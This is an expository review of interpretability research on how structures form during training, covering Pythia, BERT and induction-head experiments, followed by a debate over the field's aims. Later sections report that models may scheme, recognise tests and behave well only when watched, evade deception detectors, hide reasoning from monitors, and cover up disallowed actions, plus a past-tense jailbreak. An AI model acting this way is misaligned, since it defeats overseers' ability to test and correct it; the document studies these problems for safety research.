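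The count was much more specific to each component, but it failed inside the circuit, where it would have been most useful. Its correlation with components' own ablation effects was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that once a circuit component has formed, it becomes more important by having a stronger effect along directions that the data already constrain. A count of directions does not change with the strength of that effect, so it is the same for K = 0.01u² and K = 100u².

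The gain Fisher did best by far, but this is hardly a success for geometry alone, because the gain Fisher is very close to a small ablation. Ablation multiplies a component's output by zero, and the gain Fisher measures the effect of multiplying it by a number close to 1. It is still useful because it needs no replacement activation.

### Whether geometry can find a circuit

These results make it less likely that circuits can be identified from geometry alone. Selecting components by a rising Fisher trace would mostly pick up a trend across the model, and using the count would often miss a circuit component that was becoming more important.

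A change in a component's geometry may originate elsewhere in the model. For 33 components, Ji and colleagues divided each sizeable change in the Fisher trace among different parts of the model. The component's own weights accounted for about a fifth of the change, and earlier and later parts accounted for the rest. When the traces rose late in training, the components' own weights had typically been pushing them down.

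As with ablation, measuring redundant heads one at a time can miss their importance as a group. At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads together lowered the logit difference between the right and a wrong closing bracket by 2.80, although the effects of removing each one separately added up to less than 0.1. Across training, changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with changes in the joint effect (0.03). Measures of pairs detected some interactions beyond ordinary curvature, but the correlation was only about 0.16, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

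At the final checkpoint, an estimate of the coefficient ranked the components fairly similarly to ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, but that comparison used only 177 brackets, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for natural text. The correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when the researchers changed every weight by the same absolute amount instead of an amount relative to its usual size. This change of units also altered the overall size of the perturbations, so the effect of the units alone is unclear. Still, a method for finding unknown circuits should not depend so heavily on a choice that the theory leaves open.

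### What ordinary curvature already captures

Fisher information is a standard tool that does not require singular learning theory. In Pythia-1B, it accounted for nearly everything the coefficient estimates measured, as long as the predictions stayed the same. At the final checkpoint, the estimate ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. The part of the loss beyond ordinary curvature typically changed the count by less than a tenth of a percent.

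This may be compatible with the finding of Hoogland and colleagues that common curvature statistics did not reveal the stage boundaries in their regression model, though the two results seem to conflict. Two networks with the same trace can have very different numbers of steep directions. The two teams also studied different models, and the random walks in the smaller ones may have been affected by features of the loss further from w\*. In Pythia-1B, such walks tracked the model's gradual learning of how far back the last unmatched bracket was, but not its changes from one checkpoint to the next.

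The Pythia experiment covers one model and one artificial task, which the model learned gradually and only in part. It therefore does not directly test whether plateaus in the coefficient mark sharper changes. Induction heads would be a natural test case, but they form near the gap in Pythia's early checkpoints, so researchers would probably have to repeat that part of training and save the model more often.

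## Changing the training run to test what causes a structure

Checkpoints from an unaltered training run show only the order of events. If an attention pattern appears shortly before an ability, the pattern may have produced the ability, or both may have followed, at different speeds, from general progress in predicting text. Researchers can help separate these possibilities by forking the run: they copy a checkpoint and continue training from it several times, changing one factor, such as the data. The copies share everything before the fork, so any difference in outcome larger than random noise produces comes from the changed factor. Researchers can also make the change at the start of training. Barez and colleagues count the smeared-key models, whose altered attention let induction heads form earlier, as an experiment of this kind.

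Ablating parts of a finished network cannot replace such an experiment, partly because networks can keep structures that are no longer useful. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class. Leavitt and Morcos varied this selectivity during training and found that it often harmed performance, even though such neurons had looked ideal for interpretability. Ranadive and colleagues later showed that the selectivity is necessary only briefly, early in training.

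### When the outcome settles

Forked runs can show how soon training commits to one outcome. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of an image classifier from the same checkpoint, with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then mixed the parameters of the two finished networks, W₁ and W₂, in various proportions α and measured the error of each mixture:

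mixture = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

barrier = highest error of any mixture − average error of the two networks

A barrier near zero means that both copies ended in the same basin, a connected region of low error. When the copies separated at the start of training, mixtures did no better than guessing in all but the smallest network. The barrier practically disappeared when they separated after 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small network, and after 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Copies that separate later also have less training left to diverge. To rule this out as the explanation, the researchers gave the copies in two of the networks a full-length run after separation, regardless of when they separated, and the results were the same.

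Barez and colleagues caution that two networks without a barrier between them may still use different mechanisms. But if the basin limits which algorithms a network can learn, an intervention may have to happen early in training.

Timing also mattered in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), in which Achille and colleagues trained a network on blurred images and later switched to sharp ones. The final accuracy depended on when the blurring stopped, and the network was most sensitive to blurring at around 30 epochs. Blurring that began later did little or no harm. Turning the images upside down had no critical period, so not every early change in the data does lasting damage.

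### Syntactic attention before grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues altered the training of BERT, a masked language model that learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Earlier researchers had found attention heads in BERT that link grammatically related words, such as a noun and its adjective or a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they took the head that best tracked each grammatical relation and counted how often its strongest link joined the right pair of words.

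They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 0.50.

In all three training runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose abruptly at the start of this drop, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. Accuracy on BLiMP jumped shortly afterwards, and the jumps remained when the researchers used continuous measures. This order suggests that the syntactic attention heads made the grammatical ability possible, but among 25 BERT models trained from different seeds, those with more syntactic attention did not perform better.

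To test for causation, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

new loss = usual loss + c × (attention between grammatical neighbours)

For each pair of neighbours, the term uses the strongest attention weight that any head gives to the pair. A positive c penalises this attention and a negative c rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
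|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

Constant suppression prevented the jump in grammatical accuracy. When the researchers shifted the rise in syntactic attention to other times, the jump still came after it. This is much better evidence of causation than the order of events in an unaltered run. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. That seems too strong, because the suppressed models still scored 0.67, well above chance, and the researchers accept that a model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the grammar. More syntactic attention did not raise the BLiMP score.

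Grammatically linked words often stand next to each other, so the penalty may also have discouraged attention to nearby words in general. The researchers acknowledge that the real cause might be a closely related structure. Penalising attention between nearby words with no grammatical link would help to distinguish these explanations.

Whether the penalty helped or harmed the model depended on when the researchers lifted it. Models trained with the penalty learned another strategy, and their loss dropped at around step 6,000, long before the usual drop. The researchers suggest that this strategy treats the text more like an unordered collection of words. When they lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in the unaltered model. The loss was also slightly lower, although this advantage faded with longer training. When they kept the penalty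 until well after step 6,000, the sharp rise in syntactic attention never occurred. Models performed worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during the transition to the other strategy.

### Tracing an attention head to its training texts

Researchers can also change the training data, but they first need to know which texts matter for a given structure. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, score each training text for its influence on a single attention head:

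influence = −(gradient of the text's loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of f)

Here f measures how well the head performs its function. For an induction head, f is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token in repeated random sequences. Both gradients are taken with respect to the head's own parameters only. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, so its inverse gives less weight to directions that the training data constrain strongly.

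Suppose the head has two parameters, with curvatures of 1 and 4. A text's loss has a gradient of −1 for each, so training on the text raises both. If f has gradients of 0.5 and 2, the influence is 0.5/1 + 2/4 = 1. The second parameter has four times as much effect on f, but its higher curvature means it moves only a quarter as far, so the two contribute equally.

The derivation assumes that the network has reached a minimum of the loss, but the researchers applied the formula while heads were still forming. The retraining experiments are therefore much better evidence than the scores.

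The researchers retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, using the original settings and data order. They scored every text from the period in which the chosen attention head formed, about a million texts for the smallest model. Then they either ignored the highest-scoring texts, at most a tenth of the total, or inserted extra copies of them. Without these texts, induction heads formed later or more weakly, and with extra copies they formed sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random texts made little difference. Previous-token heads responded in a similar way.

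Many of the top texts were highly repetitive, including LaTeX and XML, which mark up documents with recurring commands or tags, as well as computer code, database records and strings of meaningless characters. This is plausible, since induction heads predict repetition, but the method might merely be finding repetitive text. To check, the researchers built a comparison set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, and matched it for entropy and subject area. This set sped up the formation of induction heads less than the high-scoring texts did. Scoring texts only by their effect on where the head attends, ignoring what it copies, also worked less well.

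The researchers then asked a language model to describe the patterns in the top 2,000 texts for the smallest Pythia model and to write programs that generate similar text. Adding the generated text raised induction scores by about 10–16% in all four models. For the largest model, these patterns worked better than patterns from its own top texts.

No special batch of texts triggered the sudden formation of the heads. High-scoring texts appeared evenly throughout training, and those from other periods also worked when the researchers moved them into the critical window. The induction score still rose noticeably after they removed a random 95% of the texts in that window. The altered and unaltered runs eventually reached similar scores, so the high-scoring texts mainly affected how fast the heads formed. This agrees with the clamping experiments, which traced the suddenness to how the circuit's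 parts depend on one another.

In-context learning improved when the researchers promoted induction heads and got worse when they suppressed them. They call this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. I think that goes too far, because the experiment changed the data, which may have affected both the heads and in-context learning. Repetitive text could also teach a model ways to use its context other than induction heads. The researchers acknowledge that hidden common causes are possible.

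Biderman and colleagues point out that all such work is ambiguous between two questions. One is how much a text affected a particular run, and the other is what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and trained again. The answers can differ because texts that come late in training affect the model more. Chen, Luo and Pan kept the original order in their main experiments, so those experiments answer the first question.

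### Turning a wanted change into data weights

Wang and Murfet start with a wanted change in a model's internals and calculate which training data would produce it. They call this patterning. The calculation relies on susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to a small shift in the data. Let μ be a list of measurements of the model's internals, h the weights of the training examples, and χ the table of susceptibilities. For small changes,

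change in μ = χ × change in h

The researchers choose the change in μ and solve for the data:

change in h = χ† × wanted change in μ

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest change in the weights that achieves the target, if any change does. For example, suppose a measurement has a susceptibility of 3 to one kind of text and 1 to another, and the target is to raise the measurement by 1. The smallest such change raises the two weights by 0.3 and 0.1, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.

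Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction circuit in a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters, the same design that Hoogland's team had studied. One pattern in the table of susceptibilities links repeated sequences to this circuit, so applying the equation here means changing the weight of the tokens in that pattern. They multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each weight.

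With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and found earlier matches more reliably. Models with the normal weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

The result for a weight of 0 is unsurprising, because a model is unlikely to learn to predict repeated sequences when doing so does not lower its loss. A simpler rule, such as giving extra weight to every repeated pair of tokens, might have worked about as well. Comparing against such a rule, as the Pythia experiments did with matched texts, would show how much the susceptibilities add.

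### Steering networks towards one bracket rule

The second target was the choice between the equal-count and nesting rules in the bracket task. Both rules fit all the training data, so singular learning theory predicts a preference for the one with the lower local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training sequences that would raise the coefficient for one rule more than for the other. Under some simplifying assumptions, the equation implies weighting each sequence by the difference between its susceptibilities in the two kinds of network.

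They measured 1,024 sequences in 30 trained networks and found two useful types. An "almost nested" sequence is correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in (()))). An "almost equal" sequence has two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and for much of its length the running count of closing brackets is higher than that of opening brackets. Both rules label all these sequences false, so the new data give a network no direct evidence of which rule to use.

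The researchers made one dataset by replacing about 37% of the false examples with almost nested sequences. They made a second by removing about two-thirds of the false examples and adding almost equal ones. They trained 100 networks on each of these datasets and 100 on the original, then tested them on unfamiliar sequences such as ))((, which only the nesting rule labels correctly.

| Added sequences | Coefficient for equal-count | Coefficient for nesting | Mean accuracy |
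|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Hardly changed | Rose | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | Fell | Fell further | 0.497 |

The almost nested sequences worked as predicted, and all 100 networks learned the equal-count rule. The almost equal sequences pushed networks toward the nesting rule, as intended, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet had expected them to raise the coefficient for equal-count. Instead, the coefficients for both rules fell, and the one for nesting fell further. Nesting still gained, because only the difference between the coefficients matters. Suppose the coefficients started at 20 for equal-count and 22 for nesting. Raising equal-count to 23 would leave nesting with the lower coefficient, but so would a fall to 19 for equal-count and 17 for nesting, which is closer to what happened.

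The researchers suggest that the changes were too large for the equation, which is exact only for infinitesimal changes in the data. Replacing so many of the false examples is a large change. The experiment is good evidence that data can steer networks between algorithms even when both algorithms fit every example. It is weaker evidence for the equation, because the networks could move in only two directions, so a wrong calculation could easily have given the right direction.

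### Cost, side effects and larger models

Measuring the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster than the computation needed for measuring. Influence scores take much less computation. Chen, Luo and Pan needed about 47 GPU-hours to score texts for the largest of their Pythia models and 384 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. But they did not retrain OLMo-2, so nobody has tested whether its high-scoring texts affect its heads.

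Individual heads may also be harder to control in larger models. When the researchers altered the data for the smallest Pythia model, the induction scores of its heads mostly moved in the same direction. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads' scores rose.

Promoting a circuit does not necessarily improve the model. In Wang and Murfet's experiment, models trained with the normal weight on repeated sequences had the lowest loss on the original data, so increasing that weight made predictions worse overall. Setting the weight to 0 also changed how the model's components responded to numbers and word endings. In the Pythia models, by contrast, repeating high-scoring texts had no noticeable effect on general prediction or factual recall.

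The clearest example of such control in a larger model concerns knowledge rather than a known circuit. Barez and colleagues describe a study by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data. The filtering removed texts that served as proxies for dangerous biological knowledge. The filtered models did not acquire that knowledge, and adversarial fine-tuning could not easily instill it.

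Even at this size, removing data can affect what a model learns from the rest. Borkar and colleagues found that deleting some personal information from the training data can make a model memorise more of the personal information that remains.

To control a structure during a large training run, developers would have to choose a measurement and an acceptable range in advance, intervene when the model leaves that range, and check that the effect lasts. Barez and colleagues found studies of the individual steps but no published system that carries out all of them at scale.

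## Disagreement over what the programme should aim for

Interpretability researchers disagree about how to divide their effort. Some want to understand networks completely, some want to solve particular safety problems with whatever method works, and others think the field should give training much more attention. Altered training runs take compute and skilled people, which leaves a laboratory with less of both for examining the model it is about to release. Few researchers want the rival work to stop, so the dispute is mostly about how to allocate additional researchers and GPUs.

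### Full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the most demanding goal, which is to understand fully how neural networks work. The essay gives Gao's own views, not necessarily the team's. Less ambitious work produces useful results sooner, but Gao thinks there are two reasons to aim for full understanding.

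One reason to study mechanisms is that behavioural tests often cannot distinguish between competing explanations. A model might behave well in every test because it has the values its developers wanted, or because it is scheming, which means pretending to have those values until it can safely act otherwise. Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging with print statements, each of which reveals only a little, and understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which tends to expose several wrong assumptions at once.

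The other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will work on the next model. If they know only that it has worked so far, it may fail without warning.

An obvious worry is that nobody could tell whether work on such a distant goal was getting anywhere. Gao proposes two kinds of measurement:

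- *Feature quality.* Researchers explain in words when a feature activates, simulate its activations from the explanation, and put them into the model in place of the real ones. The better the explanation, the less the model's performance drops.
- *Circuit faithfulness.* Researchers replace the activations that a proposed circuit treats as irrelevant and check that the model still performs as well.

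According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to make them stricter over time. Goodfire's test of neuron descriptions in a Qwen model is a later example of the first kind. Gao also thinks researchers have little reason to publish a circuit that passes a stricter test, because it may look no more impressive than an older one.

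As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. In OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The test of the newer circuits was also somewhat stricter, because the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the pretraining text rather than over the task's prompts. The comparison favours the new method, because the researchers trained the weight-sparse models to be simple, whereas GPT-2 already existed. Gao accepts that this makes the two harder to compare, but expects the techniques to extend to existing models. The next milestone would be a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

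The best objection appeared in the comments on the essay. Networks absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold, so no one could fully understand a network. A weaker goal is for a person to be able to answer any one question about the network, given enough time. This fails too, because hidden structure elsewhere in the network might invalidate the answer, and ruling that out means checking everything. A still weaker goal is to give more reliable answers than other methods do, but the commenter doubts that this deserves the name "ambitious". Backup heads and negative heads make even the weaker goal difficult in practice.

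This is a strong argument against the word "fully" but a much weaker one against the research, most of which the commenter wants to continue. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

Another commenter defended the research by pointing to a risk in training a model until a detector that reads its internals no longer finds deception. The model may have stopped deceiving, or it may now deceive in a way the detector misses. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of the deception instead, and might be harder for a model to evade. Nobody has yet shown either advantage in a large model.

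### Safety problems first

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to share the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that it had given up that goal. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

The team now starts by choosing an intermediate goal that would help artificial general intelligence (AGI) turn out well. It then looks for a proxy task, a measurable problem on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and design new ones only when those fail.

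The team's main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in activation space for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, which didn't require a detailed account of how the model recognised tests.

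The meaning of the 8% is less clear. Subtracting a direction might itself cause some misbehaviour, and Google DeepMind's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Subtracting random directions of the same size would partly check for this. Knowing what the direction does inside the model, which is the kind of knowledge Gao wants, would be a better check.

The team changed its approach for several reasons. Newer models show behaviour more worth explaining, such as recognising tests or cheating on tasks, and researchers can deliberately train a model to have a hidden goal, so they know the right answer when testing their methods. The obstacles to reverse-engineering also remained. Dictionaries still reconstructed activations imperfectly, other components still compensated for ablated ones, and modern agents take many steps and use tools, which makes their algorithms more complicated.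 The team also considers AGI within two to five years likely enough to favour work that would pay off by then. It would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' reconstruction scores and learned little from them about whether the method was useful.

Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as control. Marks and colleagues, for example, gave a model a hidden goal and had other researchers try to discover it. The two camps are therefore closer than their names suggest, and Google DeepMind calls ambitious work "one bet among several". However, Gao would judge work by how closely an explanation matches the network, while Google DeepMind would judge it by what the explanation helps people to do. By Gao's standard, the sparse circuit for closing quotation marks is a success and the test-awareness direction explains almost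 nothing, whereas Google DeepMind's standard would nearly reverse those judgements.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this way of judging research favours the wrong methods. It argues that interpretability methods have overhead that the simpler methods they compete with do not, so the ones that survive are those that beat the simpler methods, whether or not they produced any understanding. Google DeepMind's team recognises a related danger, for example that a lie detector that only detects explicit plans to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

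A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that planning for impact steers people away from important science. In the commenter's view, Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone have limited themselves to plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which can reduce risk substantially. Newton and Darwin are also examples chosen from successes, so they don't show how often curiosity leads nowhere, though they do show that requiring a near-term application would have excluded some of the best science.

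### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that interpretability could succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful. The company's interpretability team worked mainly on decomposing networks into readable components and describing how they interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates more on work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

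Lindsey gives two pressing reasons. Developers currently monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

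The other reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems and by trying to cover up disallowed actions. Explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

The programme still includes basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training. This research can overlap with practical work. For example, the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved in October, reveals intermediate steps that a model does not write out, so it could also help with monitoring. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, which will probably require studying more than finished models.

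Some in industry are still interested in the ambitious goal. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If Cammarata is right that neurons are already readable, superposition, which is one of Google DeepMind's reasons for pessimism, becomes a much weaker one. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters. But readable neurons would not stop other components from compensating for an ablated one, or shorten an agent's long sequence of actions.

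### Why the model developed that way

Both the ambitious and the pragmatic researchers mostly study finished networks, so Saphra's warning about relying on the final checkpoint applies to both. A structure in a finished network may be left over from an earlier stage of training, much as the human tailbone is left over from ancestors with tails.

Neurons that respond to a single class of image are the clearest example. Networks need them only briefly, early in training, so a researcher could label every such neuron correctly and still learn little about how the finished network classifies images.

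Ablation can partly answer this objection, since it may show that a leftover structure does nothing useful, but it does not explain why the structure formed.

Biderman and colleagues think a science of AI should explain why a model developed a behaviour, as well as why it gave a particular output. A description of a circuit applies to one set of parameters, whereas an account of training would apply to every model the same process produces. They argue that a claim about a particular neuron is at the wrong level of description if a different neuron does the same job when the model is trained with another seed.

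They propose to judge progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before:

1. *Predict.* Forecast a property of the model before training ends, and ideally before it starts.
2. *Intervene.* Notice during training that the model is developing badly, and redirect it.
3. *Design.* Choose the properties first, then construct a training process that reliably produces them.

Even a simple design problem can be beyond current methods. For example, no known training method makes an image generator show women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics. Matching the share of women in the training images to those statistics doesn't achieve this. When OpenAI's DALL-E 2 showed mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but didn't remove the bias in the model.

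Biderman and colleagues call this habit "fix it in post", after the film industry's term for leaving problems to post-production. They argue that it also makes safety training brittle. For example, further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, and rephrasing a forbidden question in the past tense can get around them.

Their example of better practice comes from research on memorisation. Before running any experiments, researchers predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text they saw later in training. The first experiments found no such effect, but later ones with better methods confirmed it. The prediction was modest, and forecasts of individual model abilities remain much less reliable than forecasts of total loss. The researchers also acknowledge that the three abilities are only signs of understanding, because someone could find a successful recipe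 by trying many without knowing why it works.

### Checking the model that exists

The most direct reply to the developmental critique is that developers must check a finished model whatever its history. Two of the 50 PolyPythias runs went badly wrong even though other seeds of the same size trained normally. Even with a theory of how training usually goes, developers would still have needed to check those two. Similarly, knowing why Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognise tests might help with the next model, but Anthropic still had to decide whether to release this one.

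Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term safeguards are often necessary and present the study of training as an addition to them. They complain that problems such as jailbreaks keep returning when developers only patch the finished model. They have in mind alternatives like O'Brien's experiment, which filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data.

Access is a more practical problem. Frontier laboratories rarely release intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers mostly study Pythia, OLMo and other open models. These are smaller or older than the models that cause the most concern, so the findings may not carry over. Lack of access limits who can do the research more than it limits the research's value. A laboratory's own staff can save and study checkpoints of its largest models, although outsiders cannot easily check what they report.

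### Competing for resources, depending on each other's results

Barez and colleagues list opportunity cost among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, which can require a lot of compute and time. Weight-sparse models need far more compute than ordinary models of the same ability, and testing what causes a structure can mean repeating a training run many times. One of Gao's defenders thinks a promising line of ambitious research might need ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. A laboratory that looks for results within 18 months would probably drop such a project, even if it were the better investment over ten years.

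Yet the different kinds of research depend on one another's results. Nanda's team could track the addition circuit through training only because they had already worked out which waves the finished network used. Researchers can use the local learning coefficient to detect a change without knowing the circuit, but they still have to look inside the network to find out what changed.

Researchers who study finished networks need other checkpoints and seeds just as much. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed the indirect object circuit through training and found that individual heads gained and lost their roles while the three main steps stayed fairly stable, a difference they could not have seen from a single checkpoint.

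One recent safety study draws on all three approaches. Shone and Dunlap started from the claim that single neurons are readable, and compared the neurons of models before and after fine-tuning. They used this comparison to test "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.
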